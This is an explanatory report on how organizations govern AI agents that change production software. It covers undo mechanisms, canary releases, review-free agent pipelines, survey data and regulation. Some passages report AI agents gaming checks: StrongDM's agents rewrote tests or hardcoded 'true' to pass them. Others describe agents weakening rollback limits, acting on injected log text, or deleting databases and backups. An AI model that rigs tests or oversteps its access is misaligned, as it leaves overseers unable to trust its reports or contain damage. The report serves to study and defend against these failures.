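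Retrying an email is fairly safe, since the worst result is a duplicate. But if the missing confirmation had been for the refund, a retry could pay the customer $160. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label on each request that lets the payment company recognize and ignore a repeat.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make this mistake by running each of 12 simulated workflows both normally and with the confirmation lost after an action had succeeded. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the normal runs. When the confirmation was lost, they recovered in 46.7% of the cases they could normally handle, and simply retrying duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

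A newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse, falling from 81% to 21% with simple retries. The surrounding software retried automatically, which may be why a better model didn't help. Adding idempotency keys raised the recovery rate of two commercial models to only 33%, because just three of the 12 services checked them. When all 12 checked them, the rate rose to 97%. Companies may gain more from fixing the services an agent uses than from buying a better agent.

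Keys didn't help when a fault occurred partway through a multi-part change. In four such workflows, agents that retried never recovered, with or without keys. Agents that checked what had already happened before they retried recovered 26% of the time.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the delay before a commit to check the task as a whole. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to the on-call team's chat channel. Each step looks routine, but together they could expose the key. Cordon makes the agent's file changes in a shadow copy, queues outgoing messages and records the sources of each result. It then checks the whole chain before anything takes effect.

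Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its main test, and imitations of existing defenses stopped 14. The researchers built those workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so it would probably stop a smaller share in ordinary use.

In a more informative test of undo, they scripted five failed tasks, ran each three times and tried to restore the original files. Cordon left no differences and took a median of about 4 milliseconds. The restore command in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, partly because it ignores files Git wasn't already tracking. A more thorough Git cleanup still failed in three of the 15 trials because it didn't restore file permissions. A company that relies on Git to undo an agent's work may therefore leave some of the agent's changes in place.

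### Production use

Nobody appears to have published results from using these methods on agents in production. Cordon ran inside a commercial agent product, but only on test tasks. The methods are common in ordinary software, though. Chang and Geng note that workflow services from Amazon and Microsoft use saga-like patterns.

*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud systems, found several operations agents in production. The published figures on these agents mostly concern diagnosis, and all come from the companies that built them. The review rates the evidence for STRATUS lower than most of these companies' reports. IBM Research's *Teams of agents can take the headaches* (2025) says its team has built an "undo button" for such agents but gives no results for it. The clearest success in live use may still be a single case in which Replit's rollback feature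 restored SaaStr's database.

### Undo in place of approval

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argued early on that people should check what an agent has done instead of what it is about to do, because it is often easier to see whether a result is right than to tell from code what will happen. They would let the agent act and let the user undo what it did. Where undo is impossible, they would limit the possible damage. For example, a user might let the agent order a pizza, accepting the risk that it goes to the wrong address, but not give it access to a bank account.

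The poor record of approval prompts strengthens this argument. If 1% of the 2,000 daily requests in the earlier example are harmful, reviewers using the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment would approve about five of those 20. They would also block about 280 harmless requests and spend 18 hours a day on reviews. A company without approvals would have to notice and reverse 15 of the 20 harmful actions to do as well, and accept whatever damage those actions did before they were reversed.

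*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) turns the idea into a formula for deciding which repairs need a person:

confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the action's estimated blast radius, Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions being considered, and r is how easily someone could undo the action, from 0 to 1. The software acts alone if the confidence is at least 0.6. Restarting a program has an r of 0.10, so a restart with a blast radius of Bmax has a confidence of 0.10, and the software refers it to a person. A restart with a third of that blast radius has a confidence of 0.70 and runs automatically.

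The formula has a serious weakness, because a smaller blast radius can make up for having no undo. An action that nobody could reverse (r = 0) would score exactly 0.6 if its blast radius were 40% of the largest, so it would run without approval. That blast radius could still be enormous if the other options were worse. If reversibility is to replace approval, a company should require a minimum r before considering anything else.

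No undo mechanism can take back disclosed information. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, deleting the sent message doesn't remove the recipient's copy. A person or software such as Cordon has to check the email before the agent sends it.

Undoing an agent's mistake also doesn't reverse what other people have already done because of it. If an agent wrongly marks a jacket as returned, the warehouse may offer it for sale again, and someone may buy a jacket the shop doesn't have. That customer is still waiting after the record is corrected. Atomix has this problem too, because it lets reversible actions take effect immediately, and outsiders can see them.

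Finally, someone has to notice the mistake while it can still be undone. Some of the failures Wu recorded stayed hidden for up to 60 days, longer than many companies would keep an undo log. Software can watch for trouble and roll back changes automatically, but it will sometimes miss harmful changes and reverse healthy ones. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends measuring both errors and gives the example of a system that reverses 18 of 20 harmful changes and two of 20 healthy ones. At those rates, if 1% of 2,000 changes were harmful, the system would reverse 18 harmful changes and 198 healthy ones. That may be acceptable for edits to a draft, but not if every reversal interrupts a service customers are using.

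## Continuous deployment when agents write the changes

Teams that practice continuous deployment have relied on automatic reversal for years, mainly for code. Agents seem to fit continuous deployment better than they fit ITIL, because automated tests can run on every change, however many there are and whoever wrote them. But the method works only if changes are small and engineers notice failures in time to reverse them, and a large volume of machine-written code makes both conditions harder to meet.

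### One change on its way to customers

Suppose an online shop adds a box for discount codes to its checkout page. The developer keeps the change small so that there is little code to search if checkout breaks. Automated tests then simulate buying a jacket with a valid code, an expired code and no code. If the tests pass, the developer merges the change into the code the whole team shares.

The new code goes to production behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn code on or off without installing anything. At first the flag is off and customers see the old page. The team then makes a canary release by turning the flag on for 5% of customers. Monitoring software compares how often checkout fails for these customers and for those who still see the old page. If the new page fails too often, the software turns the flag off. Otherwise the team turns the flag on for 25% of customers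 and then for everyone.

A canary catches frequent faults much better than rare ones. If the shop gets 100,000 checkout requests an hour and 0.1% normally fail, a 5% canary should produce about five failures an hour. A new page that fails 2% of the time would produce 100, so the software could detect the problem within minutes. A page that breaks one extra request in 10,000 would add only about 12 failures a day to the usual 120, which is hard to tell from chance. A canary also can't reveal a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. Microsoft released its gateway update in stages over several weeks, and the defect stayed hidden until November.

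The economic argument for working this way is that many small failures cost less than a few large ones. At the example company, a complete outage costs $300,000 an hour. A release that breaks the service for 5% of customers for 15 minutes costs $3,750, compared with $60,000 for the typical failure in the earlier example. If the canary caught every failure, the company could quadruple its changes to 160 a month at the same 5% failure rate and lose $30,000 a month.

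The argument is sensitive to how often failures get past the canary and how much they cost. A two-hour outage for every customer would cost $600,000. If one failure in 100 caused such an outage, it would add an average of $6,000 per failure, more than the $3,750 that a caught failure costs. A team that deploys often can therefore have a long record of cheap failures when most of its risk comes from an expensive one it hasn't had yet.

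### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, after a faulty software release. A technician copied the new code to the firm's servers, so this wasn't continuous deployment in the modern sense. But the software acted within seconds, and Knight had no dependable way to notice a bad release or reverse it. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

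Knight had written new router code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to open that morning. The router splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, and it reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. In 2005, engineers had moved the function that detected when a Power Peg order was complete, and nobody had retested the feature. If Power Peg ran again, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

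Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work. The installation was staged like a canary release but couldn't work as one, because the program that would use the new code hadn't opened yet.

When trading began on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the reused flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and traded 397 million shares.

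Knight made things worse when it tried to roll back. Engineers removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, but incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too. Rolling back a program doesn't change the messages that other systems send it. Turning off the flag or disconnecting the router would have been safer, but Knight had no procedures for an incident like this.

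Monitoring also failed. Starting at 8:01 a.m., almost 90 minutes before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop new orders. If the loss built up evenly, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so even a slow automatic cutoff would have saved most of the money. The SEC also fined Knight $12 million.

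According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the deployment could have prevented the disaster. ITIL's second reviewer could have done that check, but software that confirmed all eight servers were running the same version would also have caught the missed server, without relying on anyone to remember to check. A change board reading a description of the release would probably not have noticed the problem, because the plan was to update all eight.

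Knight's failed rollback is a particular warning for companies that let agents handle incidents. Under pressure, Knight's engineers tried undoing the latest release, which is a sensible default. An agent following the same rule would have made the same mistake sooner.

### Pipelines with little or no human review

Some teams now let agents write, test and merge changes with almost no human review. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team, which grew from three engineers to seven, that spent five months building a product in which the company's coding agent, Codex, wrote every line. The product reached about a million lines of code through roughly 1,500 merged changes. People may review a change but don't have to. Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews, answers their comments and often merges the change itself.

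The team has few checks that can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the agents often rerun it instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more than people can read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output.

Much of the engineers' effort goes into the agents' working environment, which Lopopolo calls the harness. Each agent can start its own copy of the product, click through it and read its logs, so it can check, for example, that the product starts in under 800 milliseconds. When an agent fixes a bug, it can record one video of the failure and another of the repaired version. Fixed rules limit which parts of the program may depend on which others, and when an agent breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for repairing the code. The team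 used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code. Agents now do this continuously, and people can review most of these changes in less than a minute.

Lopopolo gives no failure rate, so readers can't tell how well this works. If 5% of the 1,500 changes had failed, the product would have broken about every other day. That might be acceptable for an internal beta like this one, with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. Lopopolo also warns that the results depend heavily on the team's own tools.

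Whether to remove a check also depends on the cost of failures, not just on how many changes agents produce. Suppose a review costs $50 in time and delay and catches half of the 5% of changes that would fail. The company then pays $2,000 for each failure it prevents. Skipping the review makes sense for an internal tool whose failures cost $500 each, but not for a payment system whose failures cost $60,000, however many changes its agents produce. More output can make reviewers scarcer, which raises the cost of each review, but it doesn't lower the cost of a payment failure. *Harness Engineering*, a response on martinfowler.com to Lopopolo's post, similarly argues for directing human input to where it matters most instead of trying to eliminate it.

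StrongDM has gone further, with a rule that "code must not be reviewed by humans," according to McCarthy (2026) in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. The rule belongs to its AI team, which began with three people and was building software to manage users' permissions across several services. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, considers this the last thing anyone would be expected to build from unreviewed code.

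The team soon found that its agents cheated on tests. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing a program that always returned "true," or it could rewrite the test to match its code. StrongDM responded by writing "scenarios," which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often storing them outside the code the agents work on. A language model then judges what share of the attempts would probably satisfy the user. This preserves a form of separation of duties, because the agent that writes the code doesn't control the test. At OpenAI, by contrast, Codex writes the product, its tests and the files that define the production dashboards.

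To run the scenarios, StrongDM had agents build copies of Slack, Google Docs and four other services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services. But as Willison understood it, the agents worked largely from the services' public documentation, so the copies might lack undocumented behavior. The team would still need a canary release to find out how the software behaves with the real Slack.

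McCarthy reports no failure data either. The approach is also expensive, since McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, or $20,000 a month by Willison's calculation. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) raises the problem of responsibility and argues that existing regulation isn't ready for software that no person has reviewed. An auditor asking who approved a change would have to accept the scenario results as an answer or insist on a person's name.

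### Changing the pipeline itself

These two teams are unusual. *From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) looked at research prototypes and products from companies including GitHub, GitLab, Amazon and Google, and found that agents mostly work inside approval processes that people control. An agent might notice a failed test and write a fix, but a person usually decides whether to merge it.

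Barnes and colleagues separate this kind of work from changes to the pipeline's own rules, such as who has to approve a release or how many errors trigger a rollback. Suppose the shop's software reverses any release that causes more than 1% of checkouts to fail, and an agent is asked to get a stalled release through. The agent could repair the code or raise the limit to 5%. Either could let the release go ahead, but raising the limit would also weaken the protection against faults in every later release. None of the systems that Barnes and colleagues examined let agents change such rules without human approval.

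The vision paper draws on selected examples rather than a systematic survey, and it relies partly on vendors' descriptions of their own products. OpenAI's team appears to be an exception to the paper's main finding, because Codex writes the team's testing configuration and release tools, and people don't have to review its changes.

Barnes and colleagues worry that other companies will gradually let agents edit the pipeline's rules. A company might first let an agent write patches, then edit the testing steps, then adjust release limits. Each extension could seem reasonable on its own. An attacker could also plant misleading text in a log that the agent reads, and if the agent can edit the pipeline's rules, one successful attack could affect every release that follows. A simple precaution is to store those rules where the agents' accounts don't have write access.

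### Rollback when many changes land together

Rollback is easiest when a release contains one change and nothing has been built on it yet. A company is likely to lose both advantages if its agents write code faster than its pipeline can process it. Google Cloud warns that testing and change approval often become bottlenecks as developers produce code faster. Finished changes then wait in a queue and may be released together.

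If a release contains ten changes and each has a 5% chance of being faulty, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 40%. Rolling back the release removes the faulty change but also the nine others, which may include a security fix. If one of the ten altered the structure of a database, the old program may not be able to read the new tables. Engineers could remove only the faulty change, but they would first have to find it during an outage, and the remaining nine would be an untested combination.

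Releasing changes one at a time doesn't fully solve this if they arrive quickly. The example company's 40 changes a month come to about two per working day, and 160 would come to about eight. If a defect takes a day to notice and each later change has a 10% chance of depending on the faulty one, the chance that rolling back only the faulty change would break something rises from 19% to 57%.

Feature flags let an engineer turn off one change and leave the others running. But they also multiply the versions of the program that customers might see. Ten independent on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and a team will test only a few of them. Teams also need to remove old flags and the code they control. At Knight Capital in 2012, a reused flag activated obsolete trading code on a server that had not been updated.

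AI tools may be making changes larger as well as more frequent. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), a study by Faros, which sells software for analyzing engineering work, found that the average change was 51% larger when teams used AI heavily. Each developer merged 16% more changes, but teams deployed about 11% less often in the roughly 10% of the data that covered deployments. If those figures applied to the same teams and staffing stayed level, each deployment would contain almost twice as much changed code, which would undo much of what continuous deployment is supposed to achieve.

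Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, a report from the developer analytics company DX, also found that changes grew, nearly doubling in size, and notes that large changes are harder to debug and revert. Deployments became more frequent in most groups of companies in the report, so the Faros result on deployments may not be typical. A company can respond to the growth in changes by limiting the size of change an agent may submit and making it split anything larger.

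AI-assisted development more than doubled the number of changes Spotify merges each month, and the company responded by changing its testing and monitoring and expanding its rollback capacity, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

### A model update is also a change

A company's agents can start behaving differently even if the company controls every change to its own code. Most companies use a language model through a vendor's service. If their software requests the vendor's current model instead of a particular version, the vendor can replace the model at any time. The company's code stays the same, so no tests run and the change doesn't appear in the deployment record. Every agent may switch at once, without a canary, and the company can't roll back if the vendor has withdrawn the old version.

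A model revision can change an agent's behavior a lot even when the model's name hardly changes. McCarthy traces StrongDM's whole approach to the second revision of Claude 3.5 in October 2024. Before it, agents' mistakes built up over long coding tasks, and afterwards their work tended to improve as they went. Even though this was an improvement, a company whose approval rules depended on the old behavior would have needed to know about it. Vendors can also change the program around the model, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code.

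The remedy is to treat the model like any other component:

1. Ask for a fixed version by its full name, and record that version with every change an agent makes.
2. Before switching, run the new version on a stored set of tasks with known answers, including tasks the agent should refuse.
3. Let the new version propose actions on live work without carrying them out, and compare its proposals with the old version's.
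4. Give it a small share of real tasks, and keep the old version available until the results are in.

The stored set has to be fairly large. If the old model makes a mistake on 2% of tasks and the new one on 4%, a set of 100 tasks would produce about two mistakes from the old model and four from the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the company would need to run each model on about 1,100 tasks. Few companies are likely to have reliable answers for that many tasks, which makes the gradual release on live tasks more important.

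A company that keeps its model version fixed also misses the new model's improvements, including better resistance to hidden instructions. Vendors eventually retire old models, so a company can postpone the switch but usually can't avoid it.

### AI use and stability

DORA's surveys linked AI use to less stable software delivery in both 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in delivery stability and a 1.5% fall in throughput, according to TechTarget's *Google DORA*. Harvey and DeBellis (2025) report in *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* that in the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability.

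DORA's 2025 survey, apparently its latest annual one, measured the effects differently, so the two surveys can't show whether the stability problem grew or shrank. Both also rely on self-reports, like DORA's surveys on change approval. Teams under pressure to deliver quickly might adopt more AI and also break more things, even if the AI did no harm. Since 90% of the 2025 respondents used AI at work, the 2025 comparison is mostly between heavier and lighter users. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that it was no surprise to see speed improve before stability, which implies that stability may recover later.

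DX's figures are more recent, covering April to June 2026 at more than 500 organizations. According to Reock, the median engineer's weekly output of merged changes, adjusted for complexity, had risen 37% since the third quarter of 2025. Change failure rates had become more erratic, rising or falling by as much as three percentage points at some organizations. Starting from the industry benchmark of 4%, a three-point shift would mean 75% more or 75% fewer failures for the same number of changes. Reock gives no average change, so the data don't show that failure rates rose overall.

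Developers found code easier to understand, but their confidence that a change wouldn't break anything fell 6.1%. Recovery from failed deployments tended to take longer. Reock acknowledges that failure rates were volatile before AI but believes AI has increased the swings. The data can't establish that, because more than 90% of the developers DX studied already used AI, which left no control group. All the organizations were also DX customers, so they may measure their work more carefully than most.

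The third DORA source, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), often appears in discussions of stability, but the rise in failure rate it gives is an assumption, not a measurement. In its sample calculator, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, which InfoQ (2026) reports adds $344,000 a year in downtime costs. Kodus' *DORA 2026* gives the other inputs: deployments increase from 50 to 56 a year, each failure takes four hours to repair, and an hour of downtime costs $100,000. The annual cost of failures therefore rises from $1 million (50 × 0.05 × $400,000) to $1.344 million (56 × 0.06 × $400,000). About two-thirds of the increase comes from the higher failure rate and the rest from the additional deployments.

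The same assumption has a much larger effect on a company that quadruples its changes, as some organizations aim to do with AI coding tools. The example company would go from 40 changes a month with a 5% failure rate to 160 with a 6% failure rate, so its monthly failures would rise 4.8-fold, from 2 to 9.6. Its expected loss would increase from $120,000 to $576,000 a month. To get back to $120,000, it would have to cut the average repair time from two hours to 25 minutes.

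Most measured increases in output have been less than fourfold. If output rose by 37%, as DX reported, the same rise in the failure rate would produce 64% more failures. Changes more than doubled at Spotify, and a doubling at that higher failure rate would produce 2.4 times as many failures.

### Three figures credited to DORA

Several alarming figures about AI coding circulate as DORA findings but come from Faros. For example, *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) presents a 242% rise in incidents per change as part of DORA's report on return on investment.

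| Figure | Where it comes from | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 98% more merged changes per developer | Faros, July 2025 | Over 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams |
| 91% longer reviews | Faros, July 2025 | The same |
| 242% more incidents per change | Faros, 2026 | 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams |

The confusion is understandable because DORA published its 2025 survey two months after the first Faros report, and Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* discusses the two together. But DORA asks people about their work, while Faros takes its numbers from the software that companies use to store code, track tasks and record incidents.

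Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. This avoids comparing different companies, but it attributes to AI anything else that changed over the two years, such as layoffs or better recording of incidents. Faros also reported only statistically significant results, which tends to favor large effects. It found no such deterioration a year earlier. Bowley's *New research shows AI-assisted coding isn’t moving delivery* points out that the change failure rate was flat in the 2025 data.

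The 242% figure is also hard to reconcile with the report's other figures. Faros found 57.9% more incidents a month and 16.2% more merged changes per developer. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per change rose by about 36%. For that rate to have risen 242%, the number of changes would have had to fall by more than half. The figures may come from different groups of teams, or a few teams with almost no incidents at the start may have pushed up the average. A 36% rise would still be serious, but it is much smaller than the 242% people repeat.

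None of these sources has much evidence about agents that work alone. Faros found that agents opened fewer than 1% of changes on their own, so its results mainly describe people who use AI tools and submit the code themselves. Faros expects the results to get much worse if people leave the process, but it can't test that with its data. The teams at OpenAI and StrongDM could provide better evidence by publishing their failure rates.

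### The amplifier argument

DORA responds to worries about stability mainly by saying that AI amplifies whatever a team already does. Harvey and DeBellis argue that strong teams use AI to get better, while struggling teams' problems get worse. On this view, the instability comes from weak testing and slow feedback, and a company should fix those instead of restricting AI.

Data on speed give this some support. *Don't Panic* (Meiss, 2026) presents data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, on 28 million runs of its customers' pipelines. Throughput grew 59% overall in a year, but almost all of the growth came from the top 5% of teams. It grew 4% for the median team and not at all for the bottom quarter. These figures don't cover stability, and the top teams' throughput may have grown for reasons other than AI.

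Faros disputes the argument. It reports that organizations with mature practices and high DORA scores before adopting AI saw the same decline in quality as everyone else. If true, this would be a serious problem for DORA's view, but Faros doesn't publish separate results for mature and immature organizations, so readers can't check how similar the declines were.

The two claims may also be compatible. Suppose a strong team has one failure a month and a weak team has ten, and both numbers rise 4.8-fold. Quality has declined in the same proportion for both teams, as Faros claims, but the gap between them has grown from 9 failures a month to about 43, which could look like amplification. If the strong team repairs each failure in 15 minutes and the weak team takes four hours, monthly repair time rises from 15 minutes to 72 for the strong team and from 40 hours to 192 for the weak one.

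Good practice would then still be worth having, even though it didn't protect the strong team from more failures. That is a weaker claim than DORA's, since the strong team's customers are worse off than before. The claim also holds only if the strong team can still repair a failure in 15 minutes when its changes are larger and arrive four times as fast.

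## Which rules organizations are adopting, and why

Companies have had to choose rules for their agents before anyone has established how well good engineering practice protects them. Evidence of their choices comes from surveys of volunteers, interviews with developers and public descriptions of agents in use. Human approval and narrow permissions are common, and a sizable minority of companies release low-risk changes based on automated tests alone. There is little evidence that companies use error budgets to limit agents.

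### VentureBeat's surveys

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys its readers and panel members about how they test agents and release changes. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents said they already let certain production changes through on automated test results alone, or were building systems to allow this within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56%, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

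The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organizations that deploy agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. These respondents volunteered, and each month's group was different. Plumb reports that the rise in human approval was statistically significant, but a significance test can't correct for a change in who volunteers.

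Some of the August drop in support for unreviewed changes may reflect who answered the survey. Use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% between July and August, which is very fast for software that companies have to build into their own systems. The share of companies that fully trust automated tests had also nearly tripled between June and July, according to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*. These jumps suggest that the groups surveyed each month differed. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of the August group, compared with 44% in July, but that change doesn't explain the drop, because support also fell among them, from 88% to 61%.

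The June survey, which covered 157 companies, helps separate plans from practice. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) appears to give shares of all respondents, including those without agents, so its total of 66% isn't comparable with July's 75%. The August survey also has figures for all respondents:

| Unreviewed production changes | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some | 34% | 27% |
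| Building toward it within a year | 33% | 20% |

If the two surveys used the same base, about two-thirds of the decline was in plans to remove human review. Companies seem to have put off removing it more often than they brought it back.

They had some reason to distrust their tests. Among August respondents whose organizations test agents before deployment, 61% reported that at least one agent or AI feature had passed and then failed in front of customers in the past year. The share of organizations with at least one failure can be high even if each release is fairly safe. An organization that released 20 features, each with a 5% chance of failing after it passed, would have a 64% chance of at least one failure. The survey also has no matching figure for changes that people approved, so it can't show that human review would have prevented more failures.

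Some companies seem to have adopted the automated releases of continuous deployment without the monitoring. In June, about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic. Even if all of those were among the 34% that allowed unreviewed changes, at least one company in 11 or so was releasing such changes without the checks. These companies may first learn of a bad release from their customers.

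In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), published the same August, however, 61% of the business leaders surveyed expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them. Leaders can expect this and still keep human review for now. Their forecasts are also weak evidence of what their engineers will do.

### What developers build

Developers can describe what their agents do now, while executives may not know the details. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users. They started with contacts at large technology companies, then looked for teams in other industries and countries. They also distributed an online survey through Berkeley events, a course and professional networks. Of the 306 valid responses, they analyzed the 86 that described systems in production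 or pilot use.

In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes about ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, and in 47% it takes fewer than five. The question was optional, and 60 respondents answered it.

The study also reports that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation, but this figure needs more careful interpretation. It represents about 23 systems out of 31 answers. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose evaluation by another model and 42% chose fixed rules. Human evaluation was the most common method, but the question didn't establish that it was the main one in each system. Human evaluation here also includes both experts who judge an agent's output afterwards and engineers who approve an action before it happens.

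The interviews give more detail about which rules teams copied. One team's operations agent can only read production data, and it files bug reports for engineers to review. Another team's agent recommends a response to an incident, and an engineer carries it out. Several teams let agents write changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where software checks each change before it reaches production. One team gives its agent the same permissions as the person using it, much like the arrangement that let Kiro delete a live system at AWS.

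Sixteen of the 20 teams also fix the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't choose a different goal. Only one team allows open-ended exploration, and only inside a sandbox with rigorous automated tests.

A step limit gives a person regular chances to notice that an agent has gone wrong, but it doesn't cap the damage from a single step. PocketOS's agent destroyed a database and its backups with one request. Read-only access would have prevented that no matter how many steps the agent had taken.

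The study covers April to November 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates. The teams they studied were concentrated in the Americas, and companies with strict secrecy policies could decline to take part.

Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this pattern. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, sponsored by AWS and the automation company Workato, 43% trusted agents with only limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025). Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they plan work with their agents and write lists of forbidden actions. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, November 2026) reports clear boundaries on agents at banks, utilities and manufacturers. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate grid-planning simulations,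 and engineers make the decisions. DBS Bank uses chains of 70 to 80 agents to prepare credit memos, but people remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies themselves.

### Thirty-five deployments in the lowest band

Telukunta and colleagues scored public descriptions of 35 deployments against their CASE framework. They used case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and even job advertisements, since a company that hires people to oversee agents presumably has some oversight. Each deployment received a score from 0 to 1 on four layers: control of individual agents, control of interactions between agents, human oversight, and operations. The score depends on how many of a layer's recommended controls the sources document. The total is

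score = 0.6 × lowest layer + 0.4 × average of all four layers

All 35 deployments scored zero on interactions between agents. Twenty-eight of them scored 0.25 on each of the other three layers, for an average of 0.1875 across all four. Multiplying that by 0.4 gives a total of 0.075. The next band starts at 0.25. With a zero on one layer and the same multiplier, a company would need to average 0.83 on the other three to reach it.

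The scores may be low partly because companies don't publish their controls. The method treats an undocumented control as absent, and few companies describe how often they rehearse an emergency stop, so the scores are better evidence of what companies disclose than of how safe their agents are. Many companies may also have no controls on interactions between agents because they run few agents that interact. Telukunta and colleagues accept that this could explain part of the gap, although they judged that interactions played a part in 27% of 62 documented agent failures.

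The CASE paper also claims that companies mostly extend DevSecOps, which is DevOps with security checks built into the release process, to cover every kind of agent. It doesn't measure this, and its scores don't support it. Operations averaged 0.24, almost the same as human oversight at 0.23. If companies relied mainly on their release pipelines, operations should have scored higher, although a scale with steps of 0.25 could hide a moderate lead.

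The paper's review of 22 products gives the claim a little more support. Eight of the nine monitoring and testing products had full operations features, but only one had full human oversight features. A company that bought only such products would have more complete controls for operations than for human oversight. But the review covers only what vendors document, and companies may well add their own approval steps.

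The survey evidence for human approval doesn't refute the claim either. A developer who reads an agent's code before merging it is a human approver inside a DevOps pipeline, and DORA recommends that kind of review. VentureBeat's question about human review and Pan and colleagues' question about human intervention would each cover this developer's review and a change advisory board meeting alike. There is good evidence that companies keep people involved, but much less that they are returning to ITIL's boards.

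### What governments ask for

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a framework specifically for governing AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a May 20 update that added industry feedback and case studies.

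Singapore's framework for agentic AI combines practices from several fields. Companies should choose suitable tasks and limit each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for agentic AI*. These limits resemble the principle of least privilege in database administration. Companies should also define checkpoints that need human approval, as in ITIL. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, adds that each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent or a user.

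The framework also addresses the risk that approval becomes a formality. It recommends that companies account for automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine proposes. It also recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring alongside the checkpoints, so an approval step alone would not satisfy it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a legal requirement, but it doesn't apply yet and won't cover every agent. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law published on July 24 postponed it, according to a summary by the law firm Cooley. According to DLA Piper, the new date is December 2, 2027, for systems in listed areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU product legislation, such as safety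 components, it is August 2, 2028. The CASE paper, dated August 12, still gives the old date.

An agent that screens job applicants could therefore fall under Article 14. One that restarts a clothing shop's servers probably would not, even though the risk to the servers may be large, because the law is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page says human oversight should be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, but people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. A company might meet these requirements with approval gates, or with good monitoring and something like Google's Red Button. Article 14 comes closest to an operations rule, separation of duties, when it requires at least two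 competent people to verify critical decisions based on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a watch list. Some law enforcement and border control uses are exempt.

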